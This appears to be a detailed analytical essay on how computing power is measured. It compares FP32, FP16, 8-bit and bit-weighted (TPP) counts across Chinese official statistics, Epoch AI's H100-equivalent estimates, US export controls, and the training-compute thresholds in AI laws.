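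The blue book calculates server performance with the usual peak formula in FP32. China's 140.4 exaFLOP/s, divided among the 21.9 million ordinary servers shipped in six years, is 6.4 teraFLOP/s per server. The Chip Letter assumed 0.5 teraFLOP/s in FP64 for a cloud server. The difference in format accounts for a factor of two between the two figures, and the remaining factor of six comes from different assumptions about the average server.

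### The missing conversion factors

CAICT publishes no factors for its conversions to FP32. The blue book's main text labels the totals for AI servers and supercomputers "converted to FP32", but an appendix appears to contradict this, giving FP32 as the measure for ordinary servers, FP16 for AI servers and FP64 for supercomputers. If both are correct, CAICT starts from FP16 and FP64 speeds and then converts them.

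The 2021 white paper probably doubled the FP64 peak of supercomputers, since ordinary processors normally run FP32 twice as fast as FP64. It equates one exaFLOP/s with about five Tianhe-2A machines. Tianhe-2A, a Chinese supercomputer, has an FP64 peak of about 101 petaFLOP/s and an HPL score of 61 petaFLOP/s, so five of them reach one exaFLOP/s only if one doubles the peak.

The factor for AI servers matters much more and is harder to establish. Dividing China's 289.4 exaFLOP/s by the 1.14 million AI servers shipped over six years gives about 254 teraFLOP/s per server. Eight A100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip for much of that period, have a combined peak of 156 teraFLOP/s in FP32 on their vector units and about 2,500 in FP16 on their matrix units. The average AI server, including older and smaller ones, is unlikely to have been faster than eight A100s, so CAICT probably did not use the FP32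 speed of the vector units. Halving the FP16 speed, because FP32 numbers are twice as long, would give about 1,250 teraFLOP/s for the eight chips, which would make an average of 254 plausible.

If that is right, most of CAICT's "FP32" world total is low-precision matrix speed divided by a small number. An H100 would then count for about 495 teraFLOP/s instead of 67.

### China's AI capacity at the end of 2024

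Chinese statistics offer a test of these conventions. Two widely quoted figures for the country's AI computing power at the end of 2024, 90 exaFLOP/s and 725 exaFLOP/s, differ by a factor of eight.

The figure of 90 exaFLOP/s comes from the National Data Resource Survey working group's official report, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, which puts AI at 32 percent of a national total of 280 exaFLOP/s. The survey's chart describes that total as the capacity of computing centres. The summary of the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the same total and labels it FP32.

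The 725 figure comes from a study by IDC and the server maker Inspur. Gu Yekai, reporting on the study, gives 725.3 exaFLOP/s for 2024, an increase of 74.1 percent. This is almost certainly an FP16 figure, because it is close to a later one that is labeled FP16. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a report on the economics of computing, gives 748 exaFLOP/s at FP16 for the end of March 2025, only 3 percent more than the IDC figure three months earlier.

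Official and market-research totals could also differ in which servers they count. The industry ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (MIIT, 2023) defines computing power as the capacity of data-center servers. For the ministry's 2024 inventory, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2025) told operators to register each center with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. A market researcher's estimate can include servers in smaller rooms.

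CAICT's reports help show how much this matters, because they give separate totals for data centers and shipments. The earlier figures come from the 2022 and 2023 editions of CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书*.

| China, end of year | Data centers, exaFLOP/s | Shipments over six years, exaFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | 202 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 180 | 302 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 230 | 435 | 1.9 |

In 2023, AI made up 30 percent of the data-center total, or 69 exaFLOP/s, which leaves 161 for everything else. CAICT's shipment count puts ordinary servers and supercomputers at 146. The two counts nearly agree on conventional hardware, and the whole gap comes from AI, which is 289 exaFLOP/s in CAICT's count and 69 in the data-center inventory. If the inventory missed many machines, it should have missed ordinary servers too, since companies keep many of them in small server rooms.

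Growth of 74.1 percent also implies an IDC and Inspur figure of about 417 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2023. There are therefore three figures for China's AI capacity on that date, 69, 289 and 417 exaFLOP/s, and the first two are both labeled FP32.

The number format is therefore the most likely reason for most of the eightfold difference in 2024. AI chips usually run FP16 on matrix units and FP32 on vector units, so the ratio of FP16 to FP32 throughput varies from chip to chip and need not be two, as it is on LineShine's processors.

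| GPU | FP32 vector, teraFLOP/s | 16-bit matrix, dense, teraFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 15.7 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 and A800 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 and H800 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| H20 | 44 | 148 | 3.4 |

The A800, H800 and H20 are chips that NVIDIA adapted for China under American export controls. A stock of four A800s for every three H20s would have a ratio of 8.1, the same as 725 to 90. China's actual stock is more varied and includes many domestic chips, so this example shows only that a ratio of eight could plausibly arise without any difference in coverage. No published document breaks the ratio down.

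### Mixing the two series

The two series are easy to confuse because both are attributed to the industry ministry. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the ministry for the 280 and 90 exaFLOP/s. In August 2025 a deputy minister gave AI capacity as 788 exaFLOP/s at the end of June. People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) called this a significant increase from 90 six months earlier. That comparison implies almost ninefold growth in half a year, but the increase is 9 percent when measured against the 725 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024.

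The same confusion affects shares. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) describes 748 exaFLOP/s as 35 percent of China's total computing power, which would make the total about 2,140 exaFLOP/s, more than seven times the official 280 of three months earlier. The 35 percent is much closer to AI's share of the FP32 total, so the newspaper probably combined an FP16 amount with an FP32 percentage. The article also reports 215.5 exaFLOP/s for China's eight national computing hubs, 80.8 percent of it for AI. The hubs alone would then have 174 exaFLOP/s of AI capacity, nearly twice the national FP32 figure for AI at the end of 2024.

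Measuring progress in the wrong format can also make a policy target look trivial. The ministry's action plan aims for more than 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, with AI making up 35 percent, or about 105. The plan names no format, but it repeats CAICT's comparison with five Tianhe-2As, which fits FP32. In FP32, China was slightly ahead of schedule at the end of 2024, with 280 exaFLOP/s against a goal of 260. Comparing the FP16 figure of 748 with the AI target of 105 would wrongly suggest that China had reached about seven times its goal.

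### The 6,000-fold gap

On April 21, 2026, the ministry announced that AI capacity had reached 1,882 exaFLOP/s at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). A *South China Morning Post* story, republished as The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, compared this figure with China's entries on the TOP500 list. Some experts thought the ratio of more than 6,000 suggested a "dark pool" of unreported computing power.

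According to the article itself, the two numbers are not directly comparable. The ministry's figure uses a format designed for AI, whereas the TOP500 measures a more demanding kind of calculation. By the article's estimate, adjusting the ministry's 1,882 exaFLOP/s to the TOP500's standard would reduce it to roughly 120 to 230 exaFLOP/s, which amounts to dividing by 16 or by 8.

A divisor of sixteen matches the ratio of 16-bit to FP64 matrix speed on an A100, but a divisor of eight is too small for any of NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs and looks more like a conversion to FP32. The H20 would need a divisor of almost 150 because its FP64 peak is only about 1 teraFLOP/s. The true FP64 figure is therefore probably below 120 exaFLOP/s, and an HPL score would be lower still.

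A ratio of just over 6,000 implies that China's TOP500 entries added up to about 0.3 exaFLOP/s. The article's adjusted figure of 120 to 230 exaFLOP/s is 400 to 750 times that total. Most of the remaining gap comes from coverage, since the ministry counts AI data centers across the country and few of them are on the list. Two months later, LineShine alone added 2.2 exaFLOP/s to China's entries, which would have lowered the original ratio to about 750 without any adjustment for format.

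The figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's earlier figures. Reported capacity rose 5 percent between March and June 2025, from 748 to 788 exaFLOP/s, and then more than doubled in the next nine months. IDC had forecast 1,037 exaFLOP/s for 2025 and 2,782 for 2028. China may have installed AI chips much faster than expected, but a change in the numeric format or in which centres were counted could also explain the jump.

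### The objection from matrix units

The main objection to a single FP32 total is that it undercounts the hardware that trains AI models. An H100 counts for 67 teraFLOP/s, 7 percent of its dense 16-bit peak. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has an FP32 peak of about 83 teraFLOP/s, so an FP32 count ranks it above the H100, even though the H100 is about six times faster at the 16-bit matrix operations used in training. A world total in FP32 overweights gaming PCs relative to AI data centers, and the error grows as chip makers devote more chip area to matrix units.

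A defender of FP32 can reply that the total is meant to describe the whole stock of processors, most of which has no matrix units or rarely uses them. Vector FP32 is closer to what an ordinary program can use on any machine, and it is a sensible common unit for questions such as how much computing power the world's PCs, consoles and servers have in total.

This reply is convincing for an inventory of hardware but weak for a question about AI. It also requires the analyst to use the vector speed for every chip, including AI chips. CAICT apparently does not, so its total measures neither general-purpose speed nor training speed. A better version would count every processor at its vector FP32 peak and list the matrix units' 16-bit peak in a separate column, without adding the two together.

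## The case for counting AI chips by their low-precision peak

Researchers who track AI hardware count only chips built for neural networks, and they rate each chip by the peak speed of its matrix units in low-precision formats. They want to measure the computing power available for training and running AI models, so they leave out laptops and web servers. They use the dense peak because manufacturers publish it for almost every chip. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that voluntary benchmark results are too few to show trends reliably.

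### Epoch AI's H100 equivalent

The most widely quoted unit of this kind is the H100 equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold since 2022, calculates it in three steps:

1. Take a chip's dense peak in an 8-bit format, either FP8 or INT8.
2. Divide it by the 8-bit peak of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second.
3. Multiply the ratio by the number of chips.

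Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of chips is easier to picture than a number of operations. It chose 8-bit precision because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that the major labs also train in them. It calls the result an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from specifications.

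Converting to H100e changes the picture a lot compared with simply counting chips, as Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2024 show.

| Chip | Sold in 2024 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| TPU v5e (Google) | 1.45 million | 0.20 | 0.29 million |
| H20 | 0.96 million | 0.15 | 0.14 million |
| TPU v5p (Google) | 0.52 million | 0.46 | 0.24 million |

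The three weaker chips together outsold the H100 and H200, but they supplied only a quarter as much computing power.

Epoch AI argues that the choice of 8 bits rarely affects these ratios, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak, including the H100's. The A100, for example, reaches 624 teraOP/s in INT8 and 312 teraFLOP/s in FP16, and both figures make it 0.32 of an H100. Google's TPU v4 and AMD's MI250X are exceptions, because they are no faster in INT8 than in 16-bit formats. Counting in 16 bits would double their count in H100e, but they make up only about 45,000 H100e in the sales estimates through September 2024, so the change would add 0.3 percent to a world total of 15 million.

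The format matters much more when converting H100e back into operations per second. Fifteen million H100e is about 15,000 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and about 30,000 in FP8.

### The world total in H100 equivalents

Few chip makers disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. According to its *Methodology*, it splits NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing among the company's products, then divides each product's share by an estimated price. This gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding the versions for China. NVIDIA's chief executive has put the figures at 4 million and 3 million. Epoch AI is less sure of the numbers for other companies, and least sure of those for Amazon's Trainium chips. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

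Epoch AI's total is cumulative. It includes chips that owners have since retired and chips that have been delivered but are not yet running, so it is somewhat larger than the working stock.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that publication to January 8, 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) reported that the figure was around 20 million by May.

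The latest figures, from Epoch AI's *AI chips* in the autumn of 2026, show that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity grew at that rate from the January and May totals, the world had roughly 33 to 36 million H100e by early December. The whole TOP500 list would then be equivalent to about 1.5 percent of the world's AI hardware, rather than the 3 percent implied by the January total.

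New capacity is growing at a similar rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because a larger share were powerful models.

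China's official figures are very likely in FP16, judging by these totals. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. The world total was probably about 18 million H100e at the end of March 2026, so China would have had 1.8 million, or about 1,780 exaFLOP/s in FP16 and 3,560 in FP8. The industry ministry's figure for that date is 1,882 exaFLOP/s.

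The check works less well for the end of 2024. The world total tripled in 2025, so it must have been about 5 million H100e when the year began. A 10 percent share of that gives China 495 exaFLOP/s in FP16, but IDC and Inspur counted 725 exaFLOP/s. China's share may well have been larger then, since NVIDIA could still sell adapted chips there. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15 percent of the systems in their dataset in early 2025, which would give about 740 exaFLOP/s.

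### Growth in 16-bit and best-format speed

Pilz and colleagues count machines rather than chip sales. Their dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, which they estimate make up 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI capacity. For each machine, they add up the dense peaks of its AI chips. They report the main trends in 16-bit FLOP/s, but to qualify for the dataset, a machine must have at least 1 percent of the leading machine's speed, with each machine measured in whichever 32-, 16- or 8-bit format is fastest.

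Over those six years, AI developers moved from 32-bit training to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit. Measuring machines in a fixed format leaves out the speed developers gained by switching, while measuring each machine in its best available format may include speed that was not yet usable.

The leading machines became 2.5 times as fast each year in 16-bit FLOP/s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. About half of this growth came from more chips and half from faster ones. Comparing the leaders at the start and end of the period shows how the format changes the growth rate. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s in January 2019. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025.

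| Format | Summit, exaFLOP/s | Colossus, exaFLOP/s | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (vector) | 0.43 | 13.4 | 31 | 1.7-fold |
| 16-bit (matrix) | 3.5 | 198 | 57 | 1.9-fold |
| Best of 32, 16 and 8 bits | 3.5 | 396 | 115 | 2.2-fold |

The V100's matrix units cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, so Summit's best format is FP16, while Colossus gains another factor of two from FP8. Spread over six years, that factor adds about 12 percent a year. All three rates are below 2.5 because Summit was well above the trend when the period began. A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. The paper also says Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit, which fits the lower figure in the table.

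Individual chips show a smaller difference of the same kind. Pilz and colleagues cite AI chip performance growing 1.28-fold a year in FP32 and 1.38-fold in FP16. After six years at those rates, new chips would be 4.4 times as fast in FP32 and 6.9 times as fast in FP16.

A best-format measure grows faster only while developers can move to shorter formats, and each move raises the total once. If the measure included 4-bit formats, it would jump again as Blackwell chips replaced Hopper ones. After that, its growth would depend on the chips themselves.

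### Different definitions of an H100 equivalent

Some sources define "H100 equivalent" differently from Epoch AI. A draft treaty to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence defines it as 990 teraFLOP/s in FP16, or as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840, where TPP is peak speed multiplied by bit length. An H100 counts as one under all three definitions because its peak speed exactly doubles from 16 to 8 bits. Other chips can have different values depending on the definition.

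The MI250X, the GPU in the Frontier supercomputer, reaches 383 trillion operations per second in both FP16 and INT8 and has no FP4 arithmetic. NVIDIA's B300 reaches 2,250 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 4,500 in FP8. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis of export policy by the think tank IFP, puts the B300's FP4 speed at three times its FP8 speed, or 13,500 teraFLOP/s. The H100 has no FP4 arithmetic either, so the last row of the table compares each chip's fastest format with the H100's FP8 speed.

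| Basis of comparison | MI250X | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (matrix) | 95.7 ÷ 67 = 1.4 | 1.2 ÷ 67 = 0.02 |
| FP16 (treaty) | 383 ÷ 990 = 0.39 | 2,250 ÷ 990 = 2.3 |
| Highest TPP (treaty) | 6,128 ÷ 15,840 = 0.39 | 54,000 ÷ 15,840 = 3.4 |
| 8-bit (Epoch AI) | 383 ÷ 1,979 = 0.19 | 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.3 |
| Fastest format | 383 ÷ 1,979 = 0.19 | 13,500 ÷ 1,979 = 6.8 |

One B300 counts as 6 MI250Xs in FP16, 12 in 8-bit formats, and 35 if each chip uses its fastest format, but in FP64 one MI250X counts as about 80 B300s. The B300's 8-bit value also depends somewhat on which version is counted. Epoch AI uses the specifications of the GB300, the version NVIDIA sells in complete racks, which is about 10 percent faster and so comes to 2.5 H100e.

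These differences would have legal consequences under the treaty, which has special rules for any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents. An owner could connect seven B300s without exceeding the limit if the chips were counted by FP16 speed, but only four if they were counted by TPP, using their FP4 speed. The treaty's FP16 definition allows 41 MI250X chips, while Epoch AI's unit would allow 82. A law that uses the term "H100 equivalent" needs to name the numeric format and state which definition applies when two definitions give different counts.

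The choice also affects comparisons between countries. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips are counted in FP8, and 49 times as much if they are counted in FP4. China's total stays the same because neither Huawei's chips nor Hopper GPUs can do 4-bit arithmetic. The increase from 21 to 49 would be expected if about two-thirds of the American total came from chips that are three times as fast in FP4. IFP bases most of its comparisons on FP8, which it considered more common at frontier labs even on Blackwell chips. It adds that a Hopper GPU can get some of the benefit of FP4 by storing a model's weights in that format and calculating in FP8.

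### CPUs, gaming cards and older chips

One objection is that AI chips supply only part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's count leaves out CPUs, gaming GPUs, chips for self-driving cars and NVIDIA's L40, a weaker data-center GPU. Leaving out CPUs also excludes LineShine.

For a total in low-precision operations, most of these omissions are small. LineShine's INT8 peak of about 40 exaOP/s equals 20,000 H100e, or 0.1 percent of the world total in May 2026. CAICT put all the world's ordinary servers in 2023 at 497 exaFLOP/s in FP32, which about 500,000 H100s reach in FP16. Many server CPUs would run somewhat faster in shorter formats, but they would have to run many times faster to change the total much.

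Older AI chips add little to the total because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI's estimates include about a million A100s and A800s sold in 2022 and 2023, which equal 320,000 H100e, or 2 percent of the January 2026 total. Epoch AI also estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up about 9 percent of it, even if all of them still work.

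Gaming cards are harder to leave out of the count. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit matrix speed, so ten million of them would equal about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI acknowledges that some AI developers use such cards. The better reason for excluding them is that most are in private homes, where nobody can combine them for a large training run. This justifies leaving them out of a comparison with frontier training, but not out of an estimate of how much AI people could run on their own machines.

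### Memory and networking

Epoch AI counts the H100 and the H200 as one H100e each because they have the same peak speed, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The effect of leaving out memory is even clearer with the H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e despite having faster memory than the H100. Chips generating text for users often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating, so for that work an H20 can be equivalent to much more than 0.15 H100s.

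Epoch AI has come to a similar view. In November 2026 it introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100e therefore missed much of the growth.

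Benchmarks of single chips can show an even larger gap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports NVIDIA's own results with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model. A GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an H200 ran 1.4, a ratio of 41. The GB300's FP8 peak is only 2.5 times the H200's, and even its FP4 peak is less than eight times the H200's FP8 peak. Most of the ratio must come from something other than arithmetic speed, probably the memory and the fast links that join 72 GPUs in one rack.

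Such results call for caution. IFP examined an earlier NVIDIA claim that Blackwell was 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, and found that the company had compared a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for the H200. IFP estimated that the two chips deliver about the same performance per dollar for many kinds of inference, and that Blackwell delivers up to five times as much on the work that suits it best. An index based on inference would therefore depend heavily on which model and kind of request the analyst chose, whereas a chip's peak speed does not depend on those choices.

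Counting memory bandwidth instead would not solve the problem. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Groq's LPU, which keeps its data in memory on the processor and has no high-bandwidth memory. The LPU would add nothing to a total for high-bandwidth memory, even though it moves 150 terabytes per second, many times as much as a B200.

Trackers of AI hardware can fairly reply that these objections apply mainly to inference. IFP notes that arithmetic speed limits training more than memory bandwidth does. The size of a training run is also measured in operations, so dividing it by a chip's peak speed gives the shortest time in which the chip could do the work. This calculation isn't possible with an index of how many agents a chip can serve.

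## Weighting operations by bit width or counting them all alike

Dividing the size of a training run by the speed of a chip gives a meaningful estimate of how long the run would take only if both figures count operations the same way. Legal limits on chips and training runs also require a rule for counting operations, and governments have chosen different rules for the two. American export controls weight each operation by the bit width of its numbers, so one 16-bit multiplication counts as much as two 8-bit ones. Laws on AI models generally count every operation once, regardless of bit width.

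### Export controls before AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of fast computers since the Cold War, and its regulators need a single number for the speed of very different machines. In the 1990s they used composite theoretical performance, or CTP. For each number length that a processor supported, the exporter multiplied the rate of operations, R, by a word-length factor, L:

theoretical performance = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96

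The factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit, 1/2 for 16-bit and 5/12 for 8-bit. The exporter kept the highest result for each processor and then added up the results for all the processors in the machine, with a discount that depended on how they were connected.

Because of the constant 1/3, the factor falls more slowly than the word length. If a processor doubles its speed by halving its word length from 64 to 32 bits, its CTP rating rises by a third; going from 16 to 8 bits raises it by two-thirds. Applying the word-length factor alone to an H100's peak speeds would give 67 trillion weighted operations per second in FP64, 495 trillion in FP16 and 825 trillion in FP8. Each new short format would therefore have raised a chip's CTP rating.

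In 2006 regulators replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance, or APP, which ignores every format shorter than 64 bits:

APP = sum over all processors of W × R

Here R is the peak rate of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications, and the weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. "Vector processor" means a classic supercomputer design with very long registers, and does not include ordinary CPUs with vector units. Vector processors presumably get the higher weight because they sustained a larger share of their peak speed on real programs. If so, APP is a rough attempt to adjust peak speed toward sustained speed.

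Exporters still calculate APP. AMD (2026) lists it for all its server CPUs, in units called weighted teraflops. Its EPYC 9654 has 96 cores, each of which can do 16 FP64 operations per cycle at up to 3.7 GHz. Its peak is therefore 5.68 teraFLOP/s, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.705, the figure on AMD's list.

APP is of little use for AI chips. A control based only on APP would rank NVIDIA's B300, one of the fastest AI chips in the world, below entry-level server CPUs. With 1.2 teraFLOP/s in FP64, the B300 would score 0.36 weighted teraflops, less than the 0.47 of AMD's EPYC 4245P. Even with the vector weight of 0.9, it would score 1.08, less than the 1.31 of AMD's EPYC 4565P.

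### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China and returned to weighting operations by bit length. KPMG's compliance guide *Advanced computing and semiconductor industries* (2022) reprints the technical text. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and whose speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more. In the text's two examples, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits exactly meet the threshold. NVIDIA's A100 reaches 624 TOPS at 8 bits and 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, so it scores 4,992 in both formats.

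The notes to the rule specify several details that other ways of counting leave open. Integer and floating-point operations count alike. The speed is the highest the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure for dense matrices, which excludes the doubling for sparsity. If a chip has different scores in different formats, the exporter must use the highest.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, rewrote the rule. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand it. The agency disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. The measure has since had its current name, total processing performance, or TPP:

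TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the dense peak on a datasheet.

The definition of bit length also changed. In 2022 it was the length of the operation's longest input or output. Tensor cores often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, so under a strict reading an H100 could have scored 989 × 32, or 31,648. TPP uses the length of the numbers being multiplied, so the H100's score is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

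| Peak speed × bit length | H100 | MI250X | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 4,288 | 6,125 | 77 |
| FP32 | 2,144 | 3,062 | 2,400 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 15,824 | 6,128 | 36,000 |
| FP8 or INT8 | 15,832 | 3,064 | 36,000 |
| FP4 | none | none | 54,000 |
| TPP (the highest) | 15,832 | 6,128 | 54,000 |

The H100's 16-bit and 8-bit scores are equal apart from rounding, because the chip does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Its FP32 and FP64 scores are both below the 4,800 threshold, so exporters could avoid the threshold by rating the chip in FP64 if they were allowed to choose the format. They could do the same for AMD's MI250X by using 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip is no faster in 8-bit than in FP16 and its score is therefore half as high. A rule based on 16-bit speed alone would cover both chips but miss some CPUs with matrix units, such as the LX2 in China's LineShine,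 which scores about 3,900 in FP16 and 7,700 in INT8. Using each chip's highest score covers all three without requiring regulators to know which format a buyer will use.

Taking the maximum can count capacity that a user never gets. The B300's FP4 arithmetic is three times as fast as its FP8 arithmetic instead of twice, so its TPP is 50 percent higher than its 8-bit or 16-bit speed implies. The extra capacity counts even if someone uses the chip only for 16-bit training.

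### The definition of a supercomputer

The 2022 rule also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, and defined a supercomputer using the same weighting. As KPMG quotes it, the definition covers a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64 or 200 petaFLOP/s in FP32, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. Multiplying speed by bit length gives 6,400 for both thresholds (100 × 64 and 200 × 32).

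The FP32 alternative matters a great deal for newer chips. It takes about 83,000 B300s to reach 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64 but only about 2,700 to reach 200 petaFLOP/s in FP32. With H100s, the FP64 limit takes fewer chips to reach than the FP32 limit, about 1,500 if one counts the matrix units.

The legal definition of a supercomputer has no 16-bit limit. Under the same weighting, that limit would be 400 petaFLOP/s, which about 400 H100s or 180 B300s reach. An AI cluster can therefore be several times larger than a 16-bit limit would allow before it legally counts as a supercomputer. The definition's arithmetic is consistent, but regulators left out the formats in which AI chips are fastest and did not require the use of the highest weighted score, as they did for single chips.

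### What a bit-operation measures

Peak speed multiplied by bit length is roughly the number of bits of information that enter a chip's multipliers each second. By this measure, an H100 processes as much information in FP16 as in FP8, but in longer pieces.

The weighting is a compromise between other possible ones. A weight based on the chip area of the multipliers would count a 16-bit multiplication as nearly four 8-bit ones, while a weight based on memory and wiring would be proportional to bit length, as in TPP. Neither weighting measures how useful a calculation is to the user. For example, a climate model that needs FP64 gets nothing from FP4 units, and a neural network that tolerates FP8 gains little from the extra digits of FP64.

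Epoch AI also uses TPP, which it calls a precision-normalized measure, to track how much performance buyers of AI chips get per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, an average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year.

Even this series depends partly on the choice of format. Epoch AI rates NVIDIA's GB300 at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the end of 2025, and the GB200 at 1.76 times. The two Blackwell chips have the same 8-bit peak, but the GB300 is one and a half times as fast in FP4. Its advantage per dollar over the GB200 most likely comes from FP4 alone, and a developer who trains in FP8 would not benefit from it. Weighting by bits removes the effect of precision only for chips whose speed exactly doubles each time the bit width halves.

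### Counting every operation once

Most thresholds in AI laws apply to the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

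American laws reach a similar result with different words. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the same phrase and number. Because the phrase covers integer operations, developers can't escape the threshold by training in INT8. It doesn't weight operations by bit width, so the natural reading is that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

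*Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends counting all numerical operations the same, on the grounds that the total number of operations is the primary driver of capabilities. It acknowledges that the underlying work can differ with precision. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), adds that of two models trained with the same number of operations, one in FP32 and one in FP16, the FP32 model performs only marginally better. If so, a regulator concerned with capabilities has no reason to count the FP32 run double.

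Equal counting also avoids giving companies an incentive to lower precision just to stay under a legal threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations in any format, which is over the EU threshold. If the law instead weighted operations by bit width and set its limit at 10^25 16-bit operations, the company could switch from 16-bit numbers to FP8, halve its count to the equivalent of 6 × 10^24, and avoid the obligations with nearly the same model.

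The argument is weaker for extremely short formats, because nobody can halve the length of numbers indefinitely without harming the model. Erben and colleagues face this problem with BitNet, whose weights take only one bit each. They recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, but their example weights operations by energy, which contradicts their own rule that all operations count equally. It divides the energy of a 16-bit multiplication and addition, 7.66 picojoules, by BitNet's 0.20 picojoules, and uses the resulting factor of 38 to reduce the usual six FLOP per parameter and token to 0.16. Replacing multiplications with additions would remove at most about half of the operations, not the 97 percent implied by the example.

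When Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), they knew of only two sets of public guidelines for counting training operations: the industry brief and a draft of the Commission's guidelines. They criticize both for leaving out work such as discarded versions of a model and calculations repeated to save memory. These disputes are about which work to include, not how much each operation counts.

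### From chip time to operations

A developer who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can calculate the total without mentioning a number format. The Commission also allows the usual estimate from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilization. Only H depends on the number format, but this makes the whole estimate depend on the format too.

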